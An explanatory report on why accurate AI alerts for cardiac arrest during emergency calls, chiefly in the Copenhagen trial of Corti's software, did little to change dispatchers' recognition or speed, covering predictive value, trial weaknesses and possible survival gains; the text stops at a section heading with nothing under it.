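# Why accurate AI alerts often fail to change decisions in emergency dispatch

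## How an emergency call becomes a decision, and where an alert enters

Emergency medical dispatchers answer calls for an ambulance. They find out where the patient is and what has happened, judge the urgency, send help and instruct the caller until it arrives. Some services divide these tasks among several people. Since the late 2010s, a few call centres have tried software that analyses a call in progress and shows the dispatcher an alert, a message that suggests a condition or an action. Much of the work on these alerts concerns out-of-hospital cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping and the patient dies within minutes unless someone keeps their blood circulating.

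Such software is advisory AI, meaning AI that makes recommendations while a person keeps the decision. In the best-known trial, in Copenhagen, the software detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but showing dispatchers its alerts did not measurably increase the share of arrests they recognised. Part of the reason may be what a dispatcher is already doing by the time an alert appears.

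### From pick-up to chest compressions

In Copenhagen, the police answer calls to the emergency number, 112, and briefly confer with a medical dispatcher before passing on medical cases. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that this hand-over took about 15 seconds on average in the calls it analysed. Seven in ten dispatchers are nurses and the rest are paramedics, and all have six weeks of training for the job.

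The dispatcher needs a location before doing anything else. Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, timed 200 recorded calls to the Scottish Ambulance Service and found that call-handlers took a median of 36 seconds to get the address, phone number and other details an ambulance needs. The dispatcher then asks two questions, worded in the *Indian Society of Electrocardiology Position Statement on Improving CPR Awareness* as "Is the person conscious?" and "Are they breathing normally?" If the answer to both is no, the dispatcher should treat the case as a cardiac arrest.

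How the dispatcher gets to those answers depends on the protocol. Scotland used a scripted one at the time, the Medical Priority Dispatch System, in which the call-handler asks set questions and the answers fix the response. Copenhagen uses a criteria-based protocol, which leaves more room for the caller's own description and for the dispatcher's judgement. The choice may matter less than one would expect. In a review of 62 studies, Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, cite a comparison of scripted dispatch in Richmond, Virginia, with criteria-based dispatch in Oslo, where the two did about equally well at recognising arrests. (Recognition, here and throughout, means that the dispatcher identifies the condition during the call.)

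The caller's answers lead to a priority level, which determines what vehicle is sent, if any. In north-east England, call-handlers end each call with a code that maps to an ambulance category or to a less urgent response, such as speaking to a primary care service within the hour. *Ambulance service call handler and clinician identification of stroke* examined suspected and confirmed stroke calls there. Of the calls placed in the two lowest categories, the service handled 99% without sending anyone. For a suspected cardiac arrest in Copenhagen, by contrast, the service sends an ambulance and a second vehicle with a physician.

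While the vehicles are on their way, the dispatcher coaches the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which means pressing hard and repeatedly on the patient's chest to keep blood moving, sometimes with rescue breaths. In most places the same person does all of this. In the survey *Dispatcher-Assisted CPR in Italy*, 90% of responding centres have the person who answered the call give CPR instructions, and five centres transfer the caller to a colleague. Coaching takes time even when it goes well. In the Scottish calls, a median of 151 seconds passed between identifying the arrest and the first compression. Callers needed 40 seconds to get the patient flat on the floor after being told to, and another 50 to begin CPR once instructed.

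### Why cardiac arrest is hard to hear

The breathing question causes the most trouble. In 30% to 60% of cardiac arrests, the patient gasps for a while, a reflex called agonal breathing that moves no useful air. *A survey of factors associated with the successful recognition of agonal breathing* lists "barely breathing", sighing, gurgling, moaning and snorting among callers' descriptions. A frightened relative who hears such a noise may well say that the patient is breathing, and the dispatcher may accept the answer. Patients who gasp also survive more often than those who do not, as Juul Grabmayr and colleagues note, so gasping tends to hide the arrest in people whom CPR could still save.

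Other calls are hard for more ordinary reasons. Some callers are in another building and cannot look at the patient. Some give a diagnosis, often a wrong one, instead of describing what they see, and a few describe a seizure. Language barriers also delay recognition. In the Scottish recordings, 48% of calls had a communication problem such as a distorted line, and the caller's anger, panic or distress hindered about 45%.

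Dispatchers still recognise most cardiac arrests. A systematic review cited by Juul Grabmayr and colleagues put the share at 79%, with individual studies ranging from 46% to 98%. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* also reports 79%, which means that dispatchers in Sweden miss more than 1,200 arrests a year.

One theoretical study in the review used past calls to test whether dispatchers could skip the breathing question. Asking about both consciousness and breathing caught 90% of cardiac arrests. Asking only about consciousness caught all of them, but it tripled the number of other patients who would have received a full cardiac arrest response. Software involves the same trade-off between missed arrests and unnecessary responses.

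Farquharson and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 10% for every minute without CPR. A review of the field, *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, reports a study in which each 30-second delay in detecting the arrest was associated with a 3% drop in good neurological recovery. Calls with slow recognition may differ in other ways, but both figures suggest that delay worsens outcomes, so an aid that saved even half a minute would be worth having.

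### What a listening model does

The Copenhagen system came from Corti, a Danish company. Its software turns unedited audio into text, and a further model uses the text to make a prediction (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019, *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*). *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a closely related stroke model in more detail, which gives a good idea of how the Copenhagen system works.

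The stroke model first converts the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each pitch carries over time. From this chart, a neural network estimates which letter of the Danish alphabet the caller or call-taker is pronouncing, and a decoder combines the most likely letters into a transcript. The classifier then reduces the transcript to a record of which words and word fragments it contains, largely discarding their order. Five small neural networks each turn that record into a score between 0 and 1, and the system adjusts the scores to a common scale and averages them. If the average is above a chosen threshold, the system classifies the call as a suspected stroke.

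Wenstrup and colleagues ran their model on finished recordings. The cardiac arrest model has to work during the call, so it recalculates its probability every second from everything said so far, and an alert can appear as soon as the probability crosses a threshold. People choose that threshold. With a lower one, the model detects more arrests, and detects them earlier, but also produces more false alerts.

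The transcripts are rough, but a classifier can tolerate many errors as long as the words it relies on are transcribed correctly. *MultiQT* (Havtorn, Latko and colleagues, 2020), a Corti paper on English-language emergency calls, used a speech recogniser that got 31% of words wrong. The software was designed to track which questions the call-taker had asked (address, problem, age, breathing, consciousness), and it did somewhat better with the raw audio and the faulty transcript together than with either alone.

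Some of the words that affect a model's score come from the call-taker. When Wenstrup and colleagues deleted words one at a time to see how the stroke score changed, "ambulance" had the most influence. Their helpline handles non-urgent calls and seldom sends ambulances, so they suspect that the word marks calls where the call-taker had already recognised the danger, and that the model had learned to reproduce that judgement. Any model that uses both sides of the call runs this risk. It depends on the call-taker to ask the right questions, and its score may partly reflect what the call-taker already thinks.

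### Where call centres use AI at the end of 2026

Advice during live emergencies is a small part of what call centres do with AI. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on 3 December that 42% of US 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes centres that are evaluating a product but may never use it. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed thought AI should start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

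Centres' actual use of AI follows roughly that order. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* describes a survey in which a quarter of the centres that had adopted AI used it for live transcription and 19% for translation. Another 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. The share using AI to advise dispatchers on emergencies is probably even lower, because virtual assistants often answer non-emergency lines. Translation is also available for text messages. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) examines a text-to-911 service that advertises 55 languages.

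Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has both kinds of tool. According to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*, a voice assistant there has taken more than 220,000 non-emergency calls since 2024, while a separate product that offers dispatchers notes and suggested questions during live 911 calls is still a pilot. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). In Copenhagen, the cardiac arrest model went into daily use after the trial.

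### What accuracy means when the condition is rare

Four quantities describe how good an alert is. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model detects. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. The base rate is how common the condition is among all calls. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, follows from the other three:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

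The top line counts correct alerts, and the bottom line adds the false ones. In the Copenhagen trial the base rate was 0.66% (1,110 arrests in 169,049 calls), the sensitivity 85% and the specificity 97.4%. That gives

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.0066}{0.85 \times 0.0066 + 0.026 \times 0.9934} \approx 0.18$$

The arithmetic is easier to follow with whole calls. Out of 100,000 calls, such a model would produce these numbers:

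| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 561 | 99 | 660 |
| No cardiac arrest | 2,583 | 96,757 | 99,340 |
| Total | 3,144 | 96,856 | 100,000 |

About 82% of the model's alerts are false, even though it misses few cardiac arrests and wrongly flags fewer than 3% of other calls, because those other calls outnumber arrests by 150 to one. If one call in ten were an arrest, 78% of the model's alerts would be correct. Because arrests are so rare, small differences in specificity greatly change the share of alerts that are correct. Dispatchers in the trial had a specificity of 99.6%, only 2.2 points above the model's, yet 55.8% of the arrests they suspected were real.

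An engineer who looks at sensitivity may therefore call the model accurate, because it finds more arrests than trained staff do. It can still seem inaccurate to a dispatcher, who sees one alert at a time, since four out of five alerts are wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alert does compared with a missed arrest, and a service might reasonably accept many needless dispatches to save one life.

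### From a correct alert to a better outcome

Suppose that the alert is one of the correct ones. Several more things have to go right before the patient gains anything.

To change a decision, an alert has to arrive in time. On recordings from 2014, the Copenhagen model took a median of 44 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest, compared with 54 seconds for the dispatchers, so the typical head start was short. The dispatcher must also notice the alert while questioning a distressed caller and typing the answers. Even a correct alert changes nothing if the dispatcher has already begun the response it suggests, so it helps to separately count new alerts, meaning those in calls where that response has not yet started.

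Then the dispatcher has to believe the alert. Most such alerts turn out to be false, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the Copenhagen system gave no reasons for its conclusions. The dispatcher also needs something to do in response. In about 5% of the 2014 arrest calls with known details, the caller could not get to the patient. Finally, the action has to help. Scottish callers who thought the patient was too heavy took a median of 136 seconds to lay the patient flat, compared with 33 seconds for other callers, and an alert to the dispatcher does not make a patient easier to move.

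A correct alert leads to a benefit only if all six conditions hold. If each held 90% of the time, given the ones before it, only 53% of correct alerts would lead to a benefit (0.9 to the sixth power). The 90% is invented, but the example shows how an accurate model can have a small effect without any single step failing badly.

There are five common explanations for why alerts change so little, each involving a failure at a different point. The first is that alerts contain too little new information, because dispatchers have already recognised most of the arrests that the model flags. The second is low trust, which leads dispatchers to discount the alerts they see. The third is poor design, which makes an alert easy to overlook or unclear about what to do. The fourth is poor fit with the work, where even a well-designed alert comes when the dispatcher cannot use it or calls for a step that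 the protocol does not allow. The fifth is unclear accountability. Dispatchers who do not know who will answer for a mistaken dispatch or an ignored alert may fall back on the protocol.

The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If alerts provide too little new information, dispatchers would recognise few additional cardiac arrests even if they followed every alert. If the problem is low trust, following every alert would add many, and the gain should grow as false alerts become rarer. A clearer message should help only where the alert's design is at fault, and better timing only where the alert interferes with dispatchers' work. The effect of accountability is harder to isolate, but if accountability matters, changing the rules should alter what dispatchers do even when the software stays the same.

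## The Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts

The Copenhagen model began with a meeting in January 2016 between the region's emergency medical service and Corti, then a new company. The service's researchers had just reviewed about 1,300 recorded cardiac arrest calls to find out what distinguished the arrests that staff missed, and Corti had speech software that searched calls for patterns. Den Præhospitale Virksomhed's *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), a slide presentation from the service, gives a figure of around 250 arrests a year that nobody recognised before the ambulance arrived.

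One slide shows a mock-up of an alert. The dispatcher asks whether a man is breathing, and a relative hesitates. At 1 minute 13 seconds, the relative describes a gasping noise like snoring. Two seconds later, an alert appears with a probability above 90% of a "heart attack" (the slide's term) and a prompt to start chest compressions. The service was already planning research on how the software should alert staff and whether it could recognise arrests.

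### The test on recordings

Blomberg and colleagues first tested whether a model could recognize cardiac arrest from emergency calls. For their 2019 study, they collected calls from 2014 and kept 108,607 of them, including 918 cardiac arrests. They excluded arrests that happened in front of an ambulance crew, since those patients' hearts were still beating during the call, and arrests where someone had started CPR before phoning. They trained the model on some of the calls and tested it on others, rotating the portions so that each version of the model was tested only on calls it had not been trained on.

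The model detected 84.1% of the arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers who had taken the calls, but it had a lower specificity (97.3% against 98.8%) and positive predictive value (20.9% against 33.0%). Its median recognition time was 44 seconds, against 54 for the dispatchers. Its lead tended to be larger in difficult calls, where recognition took longer, so when both the model and the dispatcher recognised the arrest, the model was 26 seconds faster on average.

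Dispatchers had missed 253 arrests, and the model detected 117 of these. Dispatchers recognised only ten arrests that the model missed. The dispatcher had brought up consciousness in 87% of the 117 calls, compared with 96% of the recognised arrests, and the caller was more often away from the patient. An alert could plausibly help by prompting the dispatcher to ask about consciousness, but it could do less when the caller was away from the patient.

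There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, the model gave its verdict at the end of each recording. When a dispatcher had recognised an arrest, the recording would often include the CPR instructions, so the model's near-constant agreement is unsurprising. This objection does not apply to the 117 arrests that dispatchers missed, but the researchers acknowledged that a verdict at the end of a call is too late to be useful. Second, Corti ran the test itself, on audio files that the researchers had labelled, and returned the predictions to them. The researchers state that the company had no influence on the design or the results, and their funding came from two foundations. The live trial later found almost the same accuracy, which is more reassuring than the researchers' statement or the source of their funding.

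Blomberg and colleagues did not think the many false alerts ruled out using the model. They envisioned the alert prompting dispatchers to pay closer attention to the patient's breathing and consciousness, and they called for a randomised trial that would measure survival.

The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) appeared in June, three months before the trial began. It described the tool as already used in Denmark "to prevent deaths" and reported plans to try it in four other European cities that year.

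### How the trial worked

The trial ran from 1 September 2018 to 31 December 2019. All the nurses and paramedics who worked as dispatchers at the Copenhagen centre took part and gave written consent. Blomberg and colleagues used the same model as in the study on recordings, this time on live calls.

Whenever the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest in an eligible call, a random number generator assigned the call to one of two groups. Dispatchers saw an alert in the intervention group, while in the control group the system suppressed the alert but stored the time when it would have appeared. The researchers could therefore compare the same moment in calls with and without an alert.

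The alert was a conspicuous display on the dispatcher's main screen that did not otherwise interfere with the work. *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, the trial's public registry entry from Emergency Medical Services, Capital Region, Denmark, gives the wording as "Suspect cardiac arrest". This is much less detailed than the 2017 mock-up, which had a probability and a suggested action.

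Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they followed it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately, although the alert was usually wrong. The flag proposed in the 2019 study would have led them only to ask another question.

The researchers describe the trial as double-masked. Dispatchers could tell which group a call was in only if an alert appeared. A call without one looked the same whether the model had detected no cardiac arrest, had its alert suppressed or was offline. The evaluators who later listened to the recordings did not know which group a call belonged to. They filled in a 21-item questionnaire adapted from an American cardiac arrest registry, and the researchers used their answers to determine the times of recognition and of the first CPR instructions.

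The main outcome was the share of confirmed cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised. The researchers expected alerts to raise this share by ten percentage points, the gap between the model and dispatchers in the earlier study. On that basis, they calculated that they needed 356 arrests in each group.

### From 169,049 calls to 654

The trial randomised only calls that the model had flagged, and most of those turned out not to be arrests. The number of calls therefore shrinks quickly:

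| Stage | Calls |
|---|---|
| Received by the centre | 226,130 |
| Processed by the model | 169,049 |
| Flagged as suspected cardiac arrest | 5,847 |
| Randomised | 5,242 (2,581 with alert shown, 2,661 with alert suppressed) |
| Analysed as confirmed cardiac arrest | 654 (318 with alert shown, 336 with alert suppressed) |

The researchers excluded 4,588 calls after randomisation. Of these, 4,283 were false alerts, which they identified by checking each call against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. The other 305 were mostly calls where an alert had no fair chance to help or the arrest was already known, such as repeat calls about the same incident, calls forwarded by another service, and arrests where CPR had started before the call.

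Excluding calls after randomisation can bias a trial, but here the risk looks small. An alert cannot cause a cardiac arrest, but it could conceivably affect who enters the registry, which the 2019 study describes as covering arrests where a bystander began CPR or ambulance staff attempted it. If showing alerts had added many patients to the registry, the intervention group would have kept a larger share of its calls than the control group. It kept 12.3%, and the control group kept 12.6%.

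The analysis includes only arrests that the model detected, so the trial cannot show how dispatchers behave when the model misses one. The researchers also did not report how dispatchers responded to the many false alerts. The arrests in the analysis were easier to recognise than average. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those in the control group without seeing an alert, compared with 77.5% of all arrests that the system processed. Presumably, a call with enough evidence for the model to detect an arrest usually has enough for a trained nurse to recognise it too.

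### What the alerts changed

Dispatchers who saw alerts did slightly better on recognition and no better on speed.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert suppressed (336 arrests) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | 0.15 |
| Mean time to alert | 1.39 min | 1.33 min | 0.60 |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min | 0.90 |
| CPR instructions started | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | 0.47 |
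| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min | 0.82 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if alerts had no effect. By convention researchers want it below 0.05, and none of these is close. The alerts may still have helped, since the recognition counts are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of almost seven percentage points. The counts all but rule out the ten-point gain that the researchers had hoped for, which was impossible anyway because recognition in the control group was 90.5%.

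The timing suggests that the alerts did little to speed up recognition. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds later on average, while those in the control group recognised it 22 seconds after the suppressed alert would have appeared. Dispatchers who saw an alert were probably already asking about consciousness and breathing, and reached the answer at about the usual time.

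In both groups, dispatchers recognised more than nine in ten arrests but started CPR instructions in fewer than two-thirds. An alert that only identifies the arrest is unlikely to close that gap, whatever caused it.

The trial did not include survival as an outcome, despite the 2019 study's recommendation. The researchers report that 31.8% of patients in the intervention group and 28.9% in the control group regained a pulse, but they list this as a patient characteristic and do not test the difference. With groups of this size, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

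In other respects the two groups were similar. The patients' average age was 70, about four in five had collapsed at home, and roughly half of the callers were relatives. In the intervention group, 17 callers could not get to the patient, compared with 8 in the control group. This put the alerts at a disadvantage, but the difference is too small to have hidden a large benefit.

### Accuracy across all calls

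Over all the calls that the system processed, the model's accuracy closely matched its accuracy on the recordings:

| | Model, 2014 recordings | Model, live trial | Dispatchers, 2014 recordings | Dispatchers, live trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 97.4% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 17.8% | 33.0% | 55.8% |

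The software in the Copenhagen trial worked about as well on live calls as it had on recordings, although models often do worse on data their developers did not use. A drop in the software's performance therefore does not explain what went wrong in the trial.

The dispatchers' figures are less reliable. The researchers counted mistaken suspicions of cardiac arrest in 2014 by searching dispatchers' written logs for words such as "lifeless", which is a rough method. The dispatchers' live sensitivity of 77.5% covers all processed calls, including those where they saw an alert, so it does not purely measure unaided performance.

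### Weaknesses of the trial

Because the trial randomised calls rather than dispatchers, the same dispatchers worked in both groups. A dispatcher who had seen an alert in a call about snoring noises might listen for snoring in the next call, when the model's alert was suppressed. Blomberg and colleagues raise this possibility. Such learning would improve the control group's results and make the alerts look less useful than they were. Dispatchers' sensitivity rose by five points between 2014 and the trial, which is consistent with learning from the alerts, but other things may also have changed in those four years. A trial that gave alerts to only some dispatchers, or switched them on for the whole centre only in some months, would have been more likely to settle the question.

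The researchers also concede that they should have trained dispatchers more. Practice on the job would not have made up for this quickly, because the whole centre received about five alerts a day, most of them false. An individual dispatcher could go a long time without seeing a correct one.

Because its server was too small for the workload, the software was offline for 57,081 calls, a quarter of the total. The researchers found that the gaps fell evenly across dispatchers and across arrest and non-arrest calls, and they extended the trial to make up for the missed calls, so the comparison between groups should be sound. But the downtime may have damaged the dispatchers' experience of the tool. The trial also suppressed half of the alerts on the remaining calls, so dispatchers could infer nothing from the absence of an alert and had little reason to build alerts into their routine. They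 might respond differently if the same software ran reliably.

The trial also included 654 arrests instead of the planned 712. This shortfall matters less than the plan's assumption that the alerts would produce a large improvement. Detecting an improvement of two or three percentage points would have required several thousand arrests.

Registering a trial before it starts prevents researchers from changing the main outcome after seeing the data. The local ethics committee waived the requirement to register beforehand, and Blomberg and colleagues report registering the trial in August 2019, nearly a year after it began. The registry entry by Emergency Medical Services, Capital Region, Denmark was first posted on 27 December 2019, four days before enrolment ended, though the researchers may have submitted it in August and waited for the registry to publish it. Late registration is most worrying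 when a trial reports a success, because researchers who pick an outcome after seeing the data seldom pick one that shows no benefit.

Several of the published figures are inconsistent. The text gives recognition in the intervention group as 93.1% and a table gives 93.7%, but both report 296 recognised arrests, which is 93.1% of the group's 318. Another sentence swaps the two groups' totals, so the 304 recognised arrests seem to belong to the intervention group. The numbers for where patients collapsed add up to 364 in a control group of 336, which is possible only if the categories overlap. A standard two-sided test on the printed recognition counts gives a P value of about 0.23, not 0.15. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion, but anyone reusing the results should start from the counts rather than the percentages.

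### Did dispatchers ignore the alerts?

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that "it appears that dispatchers did not comply with alerts", but this is an interpretation that the trial's measurements do not establish. Compliance means doing what an alert suggests, and the conclusion has greatly helped make the trial an example of people refusing good advice from a machine.

The system recorded which alerts dispatchers followed and which they ignored, but the paper reports neither number. To analyse compliance, the researchers instead calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had followed every alert as soon as it appeared. In the intervention group, they would have recognised 22 more arrests, and the other 296 about 20 seconds sooner. The researchers also give a figure of 54 additional arrests, but 32 of these were in the control group, where dispatchers received no alerts. Following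 every alert in both groups would have meant sending 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%.

The evidence for non-compliance consists of 22 arrests that dispatchers did not recognise despite an alert, and the absence of any gain in speed. The published results do not show whether those dispatchers dismissed the alert, did not notice it, or believed it but could not get a clear answer from the caller. In the other 296 arrests, a dispatcher who ignored the alert would look much the same in the data as one who did not need it.

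The trial's outcomes also did not match the action the protocol required, which was sending vehicles. The researchers measured recognition of cardiac arrest and CPR instructions, and the paper does not compare how quickly vehicles left in the two groups. A dispatcher who saw an alert, sent the physician at once and kept questioning the caller would have complied fully. Depending on how the evaluators judged that call, the trial might have recorded recognition no earlier than without the alert, or no recognition at all.

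The researchers recommend more training, better interaction between dispatchers and software, and a model that produces fewer false alerts. These are sensible responses to low compliance, but they would achieve little if the alerts mostly duplicated what dispatchers already knew.

### After the trial

The paper, published in January 2021, advised "further consideration" before such a tool was used in clinical practice. By the end of that year the tool was in permanent use in Copenhagen, according to *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), a catalogue of AI projects from the regional government, Region Hovedstaden. In the catalogue's entry on the tool, headed "Artificial intelligence saves more lives" in translation, Freddy Lippert, who directed the emergency service and co-wrote both studies, puts recognition at 75% at best and describes the software as a chance to recognise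 10% more. That was roughly the model's advantage over dispatchers on recordings. In the trial, dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 2.6 percentage points more cardiac arrests, a difference that could have been due to chance. The entry refers to results in international journals but omits the trial result.

A decision to keep the tool is defensible, since the trial found no sign that it harmed recognition and a small benefit remained possible. The service was also interested in uses beyond cardiac arrest, and Lippert mentions work on detecting strokes, heart attacks and typical COVID-19 calls. In a news item about the service, which is its customer, Corti presents the Copenhagen project as a success that led to further uses, including COVID-19. But neither account offers evidence that alerts had begun to change what dispatchers did.

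Other papers have used the two studies in different ways. *To explain or not to explain*, a paper on whether clinical software should give reasons for its advice, takes the Copenhagen system as a case and describes it as a tool in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review of the wider field, cites the 108,607 recordings in support of machine learning's "clear potential" to help dispatchers recognise arrests. That is a fair reading of the 2019 study, which measured how well the model classifies calls. The trial tested whether dispatchers do better with the model.

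Two of the trial's researchers, Helle Collatz Christensen and Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, have since taken the approach to neighbouring Region Zealand. The 2024 research report of Præhospitalt Center, the region's emergency service, lists Christensen as head of research and Blomberg as a member of the group. They are introducing a Corti stroke model on the region's 112 line and plan to evaluate it against the Danish stroke registry in 2025. They also intend to show dispatchers which words the model based its assessment on.

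## What the Copenhagen alerts told dispatchers that they did not already know

An alert can help only in a call where the dispatcher would otherwise have made a mistake, and the Copenhagen trial contained few such calls. Blomberg and colleagues published enough counts to estimate how much the alerts could have added and how often a new alert was right. Unless a source is named, the results below are calculated from those counts rather than reported by the researchers.

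### How much room there was for improvement

Dispatchers in the control group already recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests, so following every alert could have raised the recognition rate by only 9.5 percentage points. This is a ceiling effect, in which performance without an aid is so high that little improvement is possible.

The hoped-for gain of ten percentage points was based on all arrests, but the trial enrolled only those that the model flagged. In the earlier recordings, studied by Blomberg and colleagues in 2019, the model flagged 772 arrests, and dispatchers had already recognised 655 of them (84.8%). That left about 15 points to gain, so a ten-point improvement would have required the alerts to help dispatchers recognise two-thirds of the flagged arrests they were missing.

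By the time of the trial, the room for improvement had shrunk by about another third, and the software itself may be partly responsible. According to the registry entry, as reproduced by Syfrah (2020), the researchers wanted to know whether any increase in recognition came from the alerts or from dispatchers paying more attention to cardiac arrest once the software was in place. The trial's design could not distinguish between these two explanations.

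The most an alert can improve recognition also depends on the call centre. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* reports that in 2016 dispatchers recognised 71% of cardiac arrests in Copenhagen, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in Oslo, excluding calls where CPR had already begun. A perfect aid could therefore have raised recognition in Oslo by only four percentage points.

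In the trial, dispatchers recognized 2.6 percentage points more cardiac arrests with alerts than without. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from -1.6 to 6.8 points, with no adjustment for differences between the groups. Dispatchers without alerts missed 9.5% of arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The observed gain is 27% of that maximum, and the top of the interval is 71%. The results are therefore consistent both with alerts that had no effect and with alerts that helped dispatchers recognize seven in ten of the arrests they would otherwise have missed.

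Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests in the alert group, about 8 fewer than they would have missed at the control group's rate. A trial would need about 1,740 arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size. At the original trial's pace, Copenhagen would have taken seven years to enrol both groups.

### How often a new alert was right

Positive predictive value also credits alerts that tell dispatchers what they already know. The share of new alerts that were right does not.

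Of the 4,283 false alerts, 2,764 were in calls that got the full cardiac arrest response anyway, meaning an ambulance and a physician. The other 1,519 were in calls that got a lesser response. Many patients in the first group were presumably very ill. In *When the machine is wrong*, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) found that the caller had reported the patient unconscious in 28% of the false alerts from the trial period, and that in another 13% the patient had irreversible signs of death.

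On the other side are the 54 arrests that the model flagged and dispatchers did not recognise. The share of new alerts that were right is then

$$\frac{54}{54 + 1{,}519} \approx 3.4\%$$

or about one in 29. Following all of them would have cost about 28 extra full responses for each extra arrest recognised.

This figure is approximate. The 54 arrests come from both groups, and some dispatchers in the alert group may have acted on an alert, which would remove that call from the count. If the control group had its proportionate share of the 1,519 false alerts, its figure is 32 arrests against 767 false alerts, or one in 25. Some of the 305 calls the researchers excluded for other reasons may also have contained an arrest that the dispatcher had missed.

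A bigger difficulty is that the 1,519 is based on which vehicles were sent, while the 54 is based on whether dispatchers recognized the arrest. Dispatchers' reported accuracy implies that they wrongly suspected an arrest in only about 680 calls, so most of the 2,764 patients must have got a physician for some other reason. If an alert counts as new only when the dispatcher did not suspect cardiac arrest, at least 3,600 of the false alerts were new, and only about one new alert in 68 was correct.

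On average, dispatchers who recognised an arrest did so about 20 seconds after the alert, so many correct alerts were new information when they appeared, but only for a short time. An alert that has just appeared therefore has a better than one in 29 chance of being correct. The one in 29 figure applies later, when the dispatcher has asked the usual questions and still does not think it is an arrest.

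### What recognition does for the patient

Whether a one-in-29 chance is worth acting on depends on what recognising a cardiac arrest achieves. The most relevant evidence comes from the same region. For *Recognising out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls increases bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2017), Viereck, Møller and colleagues listened to 779 calls from 2013 in which nobody had begun CPR before phoning. When dispatchers recognised the arrest, 69.3% of patients got CPR from a bystander, compared with 28.1% when they did not.

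The effect on survival is less clear. Thirty days later, 13.4% of patients with recognised arrests were alive, compared with 10.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When someone witnessed the collapse, the figures were 25.2% and 11.4%, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the number of bystanders.

A plausible reason the benefit shows up only in witnessed arrests is that CPR does little for someone whose heart stopped long before the call. Arrests that began long before the call are also easier to recognise, perhaps because the patient has stopped gasping. Viereck and colleagues found that dispatchers recognised 80.5% of unwitnessed arrests and 61.4% of witnessed ones. The recognised group therefore contained more patients whom nobody could have saved, which would hide some of the benefit of recognition.

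The cardiac arrests that the alerts could help dispatchers recognise were more often witnessed, and patients are more likely to survive a witnessed arrest. In the 2014 recordings, bystanders had witnessed 61% of the arrests that the model flagged and dispatchers missed, compared with 49% of those that dispatchers recognised.

Swedish data are less encouraging. In *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals*, 30-day survival was 7% whether or not the dispatcher recognised the arrest, although the unrecognised group had only eight survivors. In the same audit, survival was 10.5% when recognition took less than a minute and 7.1% when it took longer. None of these studies was randomised, so differences between the patients could explain part of any gap in survival.

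This evidence gives three rough estimates of how much one extra recognition raises the chance of survival. The first is the crude difference in Copenhagen, 2.5 percentage points. The second is based on bystander CPR. *Differences in emergency medical services (EMS) response time to an arrest* reports survival after a bystander-witnessed arrest of 17.5% with bystander CPR and 5.0% without it, so if recognition gives CPR to an extra 41% of patients, survival rises by about 5 points. The third assumes that recognition explains all of the 13.8-point survival difference in witnessed arrests and that unwitnessed patients gain nothing, which gives an average gain of about 8.5 points.

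All of these figures could be somewhat low for the trial period. *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* describes how Copenhagen also alerts nearby volunteers to cardiac arrests so they can help with CPR and bring a defibrillator. The region had no such scheme in 2013. In *Increased bystander intervention when volunteer responders attend out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of three Danish regions, 94% of patients got bystander CPR when a volunteer arrived before the ambulance, compared with 83% in the comparison group.

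### What a needless response costs

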